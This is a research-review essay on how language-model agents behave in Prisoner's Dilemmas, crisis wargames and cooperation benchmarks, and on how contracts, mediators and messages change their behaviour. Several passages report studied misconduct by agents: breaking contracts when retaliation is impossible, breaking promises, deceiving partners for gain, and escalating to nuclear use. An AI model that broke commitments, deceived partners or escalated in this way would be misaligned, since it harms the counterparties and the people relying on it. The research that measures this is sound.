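Suppose a researcher runs 100 setups once each, and 50 of the runs end in peace. Every setup might be a coin toss. Or half of the setups might always end in peace and the other half always in war. If p is a setup's chance of peace and m is the average of p over all setups, the variance of the outcomes splits into two parts:

m(1−m) = average of p(1−p) + variance of p between setups.

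The left side is 0.25 in both cases. With coin tosses, all of it comes from variation between runs of the same setup (0.25 + 0), while with fixed outcomes, all of it comes from differences between setups (0 + 0.25). Telling these cases apart takes at least two runs per setup, because two runs of the same setup agree only half the time if the outcome is a coin toss and always if it is fixed.

If each setup always leads to the same outcome, war can be prevented by testing every setup, keeping the peaceful ones and allowing no changes to them. If each setup is equally likely to end in peace or war, this testing would be useless, because a setup that had passed would still go to war half the time, and only about one in 1,000 would get through ten crises in peace. The agents' policies or the rules would have to change, for example by giving both sides a way to return to peace after a first attack.

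Real results are a mixture. The same calculation for Chupilkin's 320 games, 28 percent of which ended in peace, gives these shares:

| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of the same setup | 35% |
| Model | 29% |
| Version of the rules | 22% |
| Particular combinations of model and rules | 14% |

As an example of the last row, peace was 40 points higher with public messages for Gemini but only 5 points higher for GPT-5. The shares depend heavily on which models and rules Chupilkin chose. Wording and partner don't appear because every game used the same basic wording and paired a model with copies of itself.

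### Identical runs

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four open models play 50-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They ran each setup ten times, or 15 times for the smallest model. In one version the model named only its action, in another it reasoned step by step first, and in a third the prompt gave it the option of reasoning privately, out of the opponent's view.

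Each run's score is its "Nash distance", which measures how far the players were from mutual defection, the only equilibrium of a single round. If one player cooperates in a fraction x of the rounds and the other in a fraction y, the distance is √(2x² + 2y²). The score is 0 if both always defect, 2 if both always cooperate, and about 1.41 if one always cooperates and the other always defects. Two players who score 2 may still be in equilibrium in the repeated game.

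The table shows the average score, followed by the standard deviation across runs.

| Version | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 2.00 ± 0.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.44 ± 0.75 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Private reasoning | 0.43 ± 0.10 | 0.93 ± 0.55 | 0.84 ± 0.94 | 1.34 ± 0.54 |

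The three larger models cooperated in every round of every run when they answered directly. With private reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.84 ± 0.94, close to the largest possible spread for ten runs with that average. At most one or two of those runs can have ended near 0.84, and the others must have ended close to constant cooperation or constant defection. Llama-3-70B had a similar average but a much smaller spread, so more of its runs must have mixed cooperation and defection.

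A small spread means only that repeated runs under the same conditions give similar outcomes. Llama-3-70B's outcomes barely varied within either of the first two versions, but it always cooperated when it answered directly and almost always defected when it reasoned step by step.

Setting the temperature to zero removes run-to-run variance almost by definition, but the remaining outcome may not be typical. In one of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's randomly generated dilemmas, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in 98 percent of rounds at temperature zero and in 1 percent at the normal setting.

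Groups of agents can also vary too little. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that cooperation varied less among simulated agents than among human participants, with two different models. Copies of one model share a policy, while each group of people combines different policies.

### The circuit behind the constant cooperation

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes a prompt layer by layer, and a technique called the logit lens estimates which answer the model would give if it stopped after a given layer. In Llama-3-8B, the estimate favoured defection through the first 24 of 32 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95 percent, and the last layer lowered it to 39 percent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a cooperative override. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also had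 one, but ended at higher probabilities of cooperation, 82 and 59 percent.

They tested the override in Llama-3-8B in two main ways:

1. They switched off the five attention heads (components that pick out relevant parts of the prompt) that attended most to the opponent's past moves. This changed the probability of cooperation by only about 4 points, compared with 22 when they switched off all the heads in one layer. These five heads therefore don't carry the override.
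2. They compared the model's internal states after different histories and derived a direction in which those states differ. They then fixed the model's position along this direction, in one layer and at the last word of the prompt. Over 20 settings, the probability of cooperation rose steadily from 0 to about 93 percent, and the text stayed fluent.

The second test is good evidence that this direction can control the choice, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses it to choose. When they derived the direction again from three new sets of prompts, the new directions were similar to one another but almost entirely unlike the original, and fixing the model's position along them gave little control over the choice.

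These interventions also used only Llama-3-8B, the one model that defected when it answered directly. For the models that always cooperated, the only evidence is the logit lens. The paper argues that the models rank in the same order by final probability as by cooperation with step-by-step reasoning, but it counts Llama-3-70B's score of 0.00 as full cooperation. On the paper's own measure, that score means mutual defection, so the two rankings don't match. The probabilities fit the direct answers better, since the model below 50 percent defected and the two models above 50 percent cooperated.

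The override was even stronger in Llama-3-8B without instruction tuning, so it probably comes from the model's pretraining text. But GPT-4-Base, which also lacked instruction tuning, escalated the most in Rivera and colleagues' wargames, so a model that favours the word "Cooperate" is not necessarily peaceful in a crisis.

### Changes of wording

The constant cooperation of the three models that had always cooperated depended on how the actions were labeled. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", these models cooperated in only 36 to 52 percent of rounds, and their runs began to differ. Removing the name of the game or rescaling the payoffs had left their cooperation at 89 percent or more.

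Even the layout of an instruction can matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave both players nearly the same strategic persona, written either as two sentences of prose or as a bulleted list. In 30 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma games per version, pairs of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the prose and 23.0 percent with the list. The prose mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, while the list makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. Few researchers would expect that difference to decide whether a pair cooperates.

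Ye and colleagues also tested a third format (a table), three descriptions of the game, and four ways of presenting its history. The table below shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
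| Presentation of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Some rewordings have no noticeable effect. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now" and found practically the same behaviour. But testing one minor change doesn't show that a model is insensitive to wording in general.

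### Stories and payoffs

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested framing on a much larger scale in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a database of AI risks into 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each structured as one of six games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must choose whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them rapidly, while a rival faces the same choice. Each of 15 models answered for both sides in separate prompts.

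The pairs failed to reach the outcome with the highest total payoff in 39 percent of cases. This figure includes games in which both sides wanted to agree but chose different options, so not all of these failures are aggression. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47 percent of the time on average, ranging from 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In Chicken, the models reached a best joint outcome in 77 percent of cases.

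The models played each game only once, so the benchmark measures cooperative behaviour rather than a cooperative equilibrium.

To test framing, Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the share of outcomes that were Nash equilibria rose by 7.7 percentage points, and the share of best joint outcomes fell by 10.6. The effect varied widely between models. Cooperation fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family and three other models, hardly changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4o, and rose in Grok 4.1 Fast. When the models saw the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemmas without a story, both players defected 91 percent of the time.

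The stories already rank the outcomes, so numbers shouldn't change the choice of a player who cares only about its own payoff. The models probably respond to what the stories add, such as harm to the public. In the reasoning of four models, maximising one's own payoff came up 27 points less often when the pair reached the best joint outcome, though such reasoning may not have caused the choice.

Cobben and colleagues also repeated 278 scenarios five times with 13 of the models. A model's overall score typically changed by less than two points between repetitions, and 92 percent of the answers matched the most common result for their scenario. With five coin tosses, 69 percent would match on average, rather than the 50 percent they give as the level of a coin toss, but the outcomes were mostly fixed even by that standard. A model that cooperates in half of these Prisoner's Dilemmas mainly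 does so in particular stories, and a useful next step would be to find out what those stories have in common.

### Models and their successors

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured cooperation rates in 25 models, ranging from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The games mostly lasted ten rounds, had a known end, and used neutral letters to label the actions. Cooperation fell across successive versions of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 percent (GPT-4o Mini) to 6.3 percent (GPT-5 Mini), but rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 percent (Gemini 2.0) to 56.8 percent (Gemini 3).

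Affonso concludes that a model's provider is the best predictor of its cooperation. The results of Cobben and colleagues make that hard to accept as a general rule:

| Model | Cooperative moves in Affonso's repeated games | Prisoner's Dilemma stories in which both copies cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69–71.5% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69–71.5% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 18% |
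| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |

The slight differences in what the columns measure can't explain why Google's models and OpenAI's small models swap ranks between them. The length of the game may explain part of it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves up to round nine of Affonso's games and never in round ten. The only round of a game played once is also its last, so one would expect this model to defect in it. GPT-5 Nano defected in nearly every round, whatever its opponent did, but cooperated in many of the stories.

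Deadlines don't affect all models in this way. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten. This difference matters a great deal to anyone facing these models at the end of a crisis, but it would not show up in an average over the whole game.

One weakness of Affonso's ranking is that the models faced different opponents. Nine of the larger models played only against scripted strategies, once in each combination, while the other 16 also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5 percent after its opponent defected, so its overall rate depends heavily on which opponents it played.

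Results can also become impossible to check. The providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew these models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their runs.

### Partners and what models believe about them

The prompts in GT-HarmBench contain no information about the other side's model, so Cobben and colleagues could pair existing answers from different models. Excluding unreadable answers, the average rate of best joint outcomes fell from 63 percent in self-play to 57 percent in mixed pairs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell by 44 points, although its own behaviour was unchanged, because most of its partners cooperated less often than a copy of it would have.

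In a repeated game, partners also react to each other. Ye and colleagues tested the prose and list personas against four scripted opponents as well. Switching between the two formats shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the scripts, compared with 75 against a copy. A script stays the same when the persona changes, but a copy receives the new persona too, and each side then responds to the other's defections. The gap may partly reflect the choice of scripts, because one always defects and leaves little cooperation for the format to reduce. With DeepSeek V3.2, the effect was about 9 points smaller against a copy than against the scripts.

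A model's beliefs about its partner may matter more than the partner's identity. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel), which covered seven models and more than 200,000 decisions, found that models cooperated about as much with a "correlated stranger", a different agent whose choices tend to match the model's own, as with a correlated copy. This suggests that models cooperate with copies because they expect them to make the same decision, rather than because they favor their own kind. That would help rivals who use models from different developers, provided that the models' choices really are correlated.

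Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction about "rationality" had opposite effects in different model families. A plausible reason is that a rational player defects in a single Prisoner's Dilemma but may cooperate in a long one or with a correlated partner, so the instruction can support either choice. An average over models could then show no effect. If one model's rate of restraint rose from 50 to 80 percent and another's fell from 50 to 20, the average would stay at 50, but the chance that both would show restraint when they met would fall from 25 to 16 percent.

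Information about the partner can even cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. Cobben and colleagues tested six models by adding a short paragraph to each scenario that introduced one of five interventions: a message from the other side, a binding contract, a penalty, a payment or a mediator's advice. All five raised the share of best joint outcomes above the baseline of 62 percent. Contracts had the smallest effect, at 3 percentage points, and the mediator had the largest, at 31. But the mediator's paragraph recommended the cooperative action, so much of its effect may reflect the models' willingness to follow advice.

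In Chicken, contracts raised the crash rate from 6 percent to 38 percent, and messages raised it to 26 percent. Each player read that the other had signed a contract to swerve or had promised to, and the best reply to a driver who will swerve is to go straight. Real contracts would have bound both drivers, but the paragraph each player read mentioned only the other's obligation.

### Forecasts from a few scenarios

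If much of the variation is systematic, a few tests might be enough to predict how a model will behave elsewhere. Za and colleagues developed a prediction method that needs only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios. In new scenarios, its predictions accounted for an average of 51% of the variance in behaviour (R² = 0.51) and a maximum of 70%.

With an R² of 0.51, a forecast's typical error is √0.49, or 70 percent, of the original spread. Suppose a model's cooperation rates in different scenarios have a standard deviation of 30 points. Always guessing the average would typically be off by 30 points, and the forecast would be off by 21. Even the best result, an R² of 0.70, would leave an error of about 16 points. Forecasts this accurate help separate generally cooperative models from hostile ones, but they are much too coarse to certify that a pair will cooperate.

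It is unclear from the score where the other 49 percent comes from. Some of it may come from random sampling, which no forecast can predict, and some from a model's reaction to particular words or partners, which more calibration scenarios might capture. Repeating the same scenarios would help separate the two. A forecast of average behaviour may also miss a rare attack, which matters when the first attack ends the game.

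### Small risks and long crises

If each side shows restraint with probability q in every round, independently of the other, peace survives n rounds with probability q²ⁿ.

| Restraint per side and round | Peace after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 98% |

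A model that chose not to attack 99 times out of 100 would look very safe in a benchmark, but two such models would probably be at war before round 50. For a 99 percent chance of peace through 50 rounds, each model could attack only about once in 10,000 moves.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every round, which wasn't true of Chupilkin's basic game. Nearly all the wars there began in the first round, and games that got past it stayed peaceful. In such a game, ten rounds are hardly more dangerous than one. But each new crisis starts with an empty history, so the first-round risk returns and adds up over crises instead of rounds.

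Ruling out small risks takes many runs. If n independent runs all end in peace, the highest war rate r still compatible with that result at the 95 percent level solves (1−r)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives roughly 3/n:

| Peaceful runs without a war | War rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Bounding the rate of war at 1 percent takes about 300 runs if none of them has a war, and about 470 if one does. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* found that its estimates improved little after 10 to 20 simulations. That may be enough to estimate an average, but after 10 to 20 runs without a war, the true rate could still be one game in seven or higher.

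If every run uses the same wording, the bound applies only to that wording. To bound the average risk across all the wordings that users might write, an experimenter can draw a new one at random for each run. Suppose that half of these wordings always led to peace and the other half always led to war. An experimenter who ran one wording 300 times would see 300 identical outcomes and, if they were all peaceful, could easily conclude that war was impossible. Running 300 randomly drawn wordings once each would usually give a war rate within six percentage points of 50 percent.

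## Changes to the game that support cooperation

Agents that would attack under one set of rules may cooperate under another. Tewolde and colleagues tested this in CoopEval (ICML 2026) by keeping the models and basic games the same and changing only the rules around the games.

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without built-in reasoning. They played four social dilemmas, in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off:

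- the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- a Public Goods game, where three players decide whether to pay a point into a pot that grows by half and is split equally
- the Traveler's Dilemma, where two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 and the cheaper one gains at the other's expense
- a Trust Game, where one player decides whether to invest more money and the other decides whether to share the returns

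When they played a single round with no added rules, the newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o often cooperated.

### Four mechanisms and one theorem

CoopEval compares four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. With reputation, players get new partners every round and see how those partners behaved before. A simple version shows only the partner's own recent rounds, while a fuller version adds the records of the partner's earlier partners, and so on. With mediation, a player can hand its move to a mediator, a program that chooses according to how many players have delegated. With contracts, the players agree on payments that depend on their actions. The models themselves propose the mediators and contracts and vote on which to use, and a contract takes effect only if everyone signs it.

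Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual attack, and another outcome that every player prefers, such as mutual restraint. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism then has a subgame perfect equilibrium with the payoffs of the better outcome. For repetition and reputation, δ must also be high enough. In every case, the proof relies on the threat of going back to the bad equilibrium:

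1. **Repetition:** The players use grim trigger.
2. **Reputation:** Every player starts with a good name and loses it for ever by defecting against partners who all have good names. Players cooperate with the good and defect against the bad. Punishing a bad player doesn't harm the punisher's name, but others can see that only if they know the victim's history. The proof therefore needs the fuller version. For the simple one, Tewolde and colleagues prove only a Nash equilibrium.
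3. **Mediation:** The mediator restrains if both players delegate and attacks if only one does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. If the partner attacks independently, delegating still brings 1, the best available.
4. **Contracts:** Anyone who restrains collects a payment from the other player. With a payment of 2, restraint brings 2 points whatever the other does. If both restrain, the payments cancel out, and if the other attacks, the payment replaces the lost points. Attacking brings only 1 point in either case.

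### How the mechanisms performed

Every combination of models played each game three times under each mechanism except reputation, where partners change. In the table, 0 is the payoff from mutual defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The last column gives the average after simulated selection.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average | After selection |
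|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts had the highest average score, mostly because of their results in the Public Goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they did barely better than mediation. With these payoffs, the Prisoner's Dilemma score equals the share of cooperative moves, so players under contracts still defected in about 16 percent of moves. That rate might be acceptable in business, but it would be too high between two nuclear powers.

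The results also depended heavily on which models were playing. The next table gives each model's average score across all its partners, including copies of itself.

| Model | Repetition | Reputation, simple | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
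| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which also lowered the payoff of any partner that had delegated. Under contracts, Gemini earned more than it would have under full cooperation, because other players paid it. Tewolde and colleagues called Claude sometimes "overly nice". In the Public Goods game with contracts, Claude averaged less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. A contract can therefore raise the total payoff and still leave one player worse off than it would have been with no agreement.

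### Why selection favours cooperation here

The selection process, called replicator dynamics, simulates users switching to models that earn higher payoffs. All six models start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, the program multiplies each model's share by e^(0.1f), where f is that model's average payoff against the current population, then rescales the shares to sum to 1.

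A simplified Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this helps under repetition. Suppose some players use grim trigger, the others always attack, and δ is 0.8. Weighting each round by its chance of being reached, two grim-trigger players average 2 points per round and two attackers average 1. When a grim-trigger player meets an attacker, the attacker averages 1.4 and the grim-trigger player 0.8. If half of the population uses grim trigger, its users average 1.4 points and the attackers 1.2. Grim trigger then spreads, which gives its users more partners who cooperate and widens their lead.

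But if fewer than a quarter of the players use grim trigger at the start, the attackers earn more and take over. A quarter is also the required p, the confidence a player needs in its partner's restraint, when δ=0.8. Selection can therefore strengthen cooperation that is already common enough, but it can also eliminate cooperation. In CoopEval, selection with no mechanism in place lowered the average score from 0.072 to 0.021.

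Rivals in a crisis can't count on this process, because it needs many interactions and somebody has to bear the losses from the models that do badly. A government might replace its model after a failed trade negotiation, but it might not be able to after a nuclear war.

### Changing partners, and rules that models understand

Repetition was much less effective when partners changed. Under the reputation rules, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score under the simple version of these rules fell from 0.54 at δ=0.7 to 0.32 at δ=0.9, even though a longer expected game should make a good reputation more valuable.

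Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can understand what a mechanism changes and act on it. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret a long history and guess what the partner is like. The models' reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 percent of decisions under reputation, far more often than under the other mechanisms.

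The fuller histories also did worse on average, which might mean that the extra information was clutter. But when Tewolde and colleagues varied δ and the length of the history in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the fuller version did better in two of the five settings, which weakens that evidence. A better test would keep the histories the same and explain the good-name rule in the prompt. If cooperation then rose sharply, the models had probably lacked a shared way to interpret the records.

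Tewolde also cautions that CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. Voting on proposals may have helped mediation and contracts, and a reputation system with an agreed social norm might have done better.

### Who would enforce the contract?

In CoopEval, a program makes the payments, so nobody can sign a contract and then refuse to pay. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) removed that guarantee. Its agents carried out a catering contract over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries, and only the other party could punish a breach. That party was a program that kept to the contract until the agent broke it.

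Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and whether it was the customer or the supplier. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods, when the supplier could no longer respond. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't reduce the breaches. Prompts that forbade unilateral breaches, or described repeated dealings that made them costly, cut the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents also earned less. In a crisis, each government writes its own agent's prompt, so each would have a reason to leave such instructions out.

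Automatic execution prevents broken promises when a program controls everything that the parties have promised. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a board by paying with coloured chips, some of which only the partner owned. Without contracts, the agents broke an average of 32 percent of their promises to pay for each other's moves, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen3-30B. Contracts that automatically transferred the chips raised the joint score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum.

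The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61 percent of games without a contract and 79 percent with an automatic one. When the contract was left in ordinary language and another model interpreted it, both finished in only 46 percent, largely because agents relied on incomplete agreements and stopped making the other trades they needed. On boards where only one player needed help, automatic contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. A militarily superior state might similarly see little reason to sign an agreement with a weaker one.

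No program controls the forces of two rival states. The payment may also be too small to make restraint safe. Suppose the victim of a surprise attack loses 20 points in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. If the attacker must pay the victim 2 points, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but a player who restrains and is attacked ends up with −18 instead of the 1 point from fighting back. Restraint is then the better choice only if the other side is at least 95 percent likely to restrain as well. To make restraint the best choice whatever the other side does, the payment would have to exceed 21 points, and someone would have to enforce it against a state that had just won a war.

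Another difficulty, raised in *Agent Contracts* (2026), is that developers usually create an agent for one task and then discard it, so nobody can punish the agent itself later. The paper's solution is for the system to shut down an agent when it breaks a limit. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) offers a way to enforce agreed constraints on what an agent does within a system, without either party having to trust or inspect the other's agent. Rivals could use such tools for a shared channel or database, but the tools can't constrain a missile that isn't connected to the system.

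### Who would trust the mediator?

CoopEval's mediator makes the decision for the players. To use one, both governments would have to give it real control of their forces, believe it would follow its published plan, and be sure the other side had no weapons in reserve. A side that delegated half its missiles and kept the rest could let the mediator restrain its rival and then strike.

In theory, mediation protects a side that delegates alone, because the mediator then attacks on its behalf. In a nuclear crisis, this protection would be dangerous, because a fault that made the mediator miss one side's delegation could cause it to attack and start a war.

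Most governments would probably accept only a mediator that gives advice. In GT-HarmBench, a mediator's recommendation raised the share of best joint outcomes more than any other intervention. But advice doesn't change the payoffs, so in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, attacking is still the best reply to a rival who follows the advice. In a Stag Hunt, a recommendation to restrain can be enough, because a player who expects the other to follow it does best by following it too.

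### What messages can do

The same distinction applies to messages. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let four players in a Stag Hunt each send one word before choosing. In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0 to 48.3 percent. In groups of two pairs of models, each pair from one family, cooperation stayed at about 50 percent, but the players coordinated better and their average payoff rose from 17.9 to 30.0.

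Messages helped less where the players' interests conflicted. In a repeated Public Goods game with punishment, where contributions were multiplied by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 percent. Average payoffs fell from 184 to 128, however, because players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions to 100 percent and payoffs rose slightly. But if four players share the pot equally, a multiplier of 4 gives each player back everything they contribute, so contributing doesn't reduce their own payoff.

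Agents can't always believe a rival's messages. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models departed from a publicly announced action in 56.6 percent of single-round scenarios. However, the researchers had chosen the announcements, so the models weren't breaking their own promises. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) had some agents play honestly and others deceptively. Honest agents used messages to coordinate and to recover from accidental defections, while deceptive agents used them to excuse their defections. Deceivers died out in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a victim can stop cooperating with one partner, but they profited in a public goods game, where nobody can exclude them from the benefits. A victim also can't withdraw cooperation after a first strike that ends the game.

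Messages can also make play steadier. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran more than 19,000 ten-round games with four small models. Letting agents send one sentence before each move cut the rate at which they changed their action between rounds from 63.8 to 18.9 percent, and mutual cooperation rose. Most of the drop came from two models that had alternated almost every round without messages. The other two models changed much less, and messages made play less steady in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story.

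### Lessons, prompts and temperature

Some remedies change what the agent reads rather than the rules of the game. Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation by having models play a sequence of increasingly complex games before the Public Goods game with punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, and the experimenters added it to later prompts. The full sequence lowered payoffs by 27.4 percent compared with no training, and the same games in random order lowered them by 14 percent.

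The lessons caused the drop in payoffs. When Madmoun and Lahlou kept the sequence of games but replaced the lessons with neutral sentences such as "Consider your options carefully", payoffs rose above those of the untrained group. The early games had been very short Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which defection makes sense, and the agents applied that conclusion to a longer game in which cooperation could work. Agents showed this "learned pessimism" in 62 percent of the reasoning the researchers examined. A military model that reads summaries of past betrayals before each crisis might be affected in the same way, although nobody has tested this.

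*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports more encouraging results from a version of Rivera and colleagues' wargame. Mistral-7B, a small open model, played all eight nations in ten runs per setting. The table gives the average escalation score per nation.

| Setting | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, standard prompt | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
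| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Asked to balance aims against the risk of a reaction | 4.61 | −28% |
| Asked to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The nations still escalated under every setting, but by the last day their escalation scores were about 40 percent lower with either the lowest temperature or the de-escalation prompt. With that prompt, no nation used nuclear weapons in any of the ten runs, though ten runs are too few to rule out nuclear use in up to a quarter of games.

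A lower temperature should help only if the model's most likely answer is peaceful. GPT-5 attacked about 78 percent of the time in the first round of Chupilkin's game, so at a temperature near zero it would probably attack almost every time. The de-escalation prompt seems more promising, but results from a single small model give little idea of how current models would respond.

All eight nations also received the same prompt, so the wargame didn't test what happens when only one side adopts it. In the repeated crisis game with δ=0.9 and a loss of 20 points for the victim of a surprise attack, a side does best to restrain only if it is at least 72 percent confident that the other will too. Suppose a new prompt makes one side 90 percent likely to restrain. If its rival knows this, the rival does best to restrain too. If the rival still puts the chance at 50 percent, it attacks, and the side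 that restrains takes the 20-point loss. A secret change of prompt can therefore leave a side exposed without reassuring its rival. Announcing the change doesn't solve the problem unless the rival can verify it, because a side planning an attack would make the same announcement.

### What rivals could still agree on

Tewolde argues for shared infrastructure because the designers of a system often can't control the goals of the agents that use it. Prompts and training that encourage kindness work only if every operator adopts them, while a good mechanism can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents too. This argument is strongest for a marketplace whose owner sets the rules. No one has that role among rival states, but they could agree on narrower arrangements before a crisis.

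An agreed way to report accidents could help players cooperate. Payne's players treated accidents as deliberate escalation, while GPT-4 became forgiving once it was told that mistakes could happen. But an attacker could call a deliberate strike an accident, so the reports would need evidence that the other side could check.

Countries could put down deposits in advance, so that no one has to collect payments after a war. If each side placed 2 points with a third country and lost them by attacking, the reward for a surprise attack in the single-round game would fall from 3 points to 1, below the 2 points from mutual restraint. The third country would still have to decide who attacked first, and no realistic deposit would match the stakes of a nuclear war.

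Measures that make a surprise attack less damaging need no enforcement once a crisis has begun. For instance, the two sides could agree to keep forces away from a border to give each other more warning. If this reduced the victim's loss from 20 points to 2 in the repeated game with δ=0.9, the confidence that each side needs in the other would fall from 72 to 27 percent. Each side would need to be able to see that the other's forces had stayed back, but not to know which model the other used or what was in its prompt.

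Tewolde also proposes "mechanism cards", short documents that would list what a mechanism requires, what it guarantees, which version people have tested and how it has failed. A card should also record any harm the cooperation does to others. For example, two great powers might avoid a war by dividing up a smaller neighbour, and a benchmark that counted only their own payoffs would give them a perfect score.
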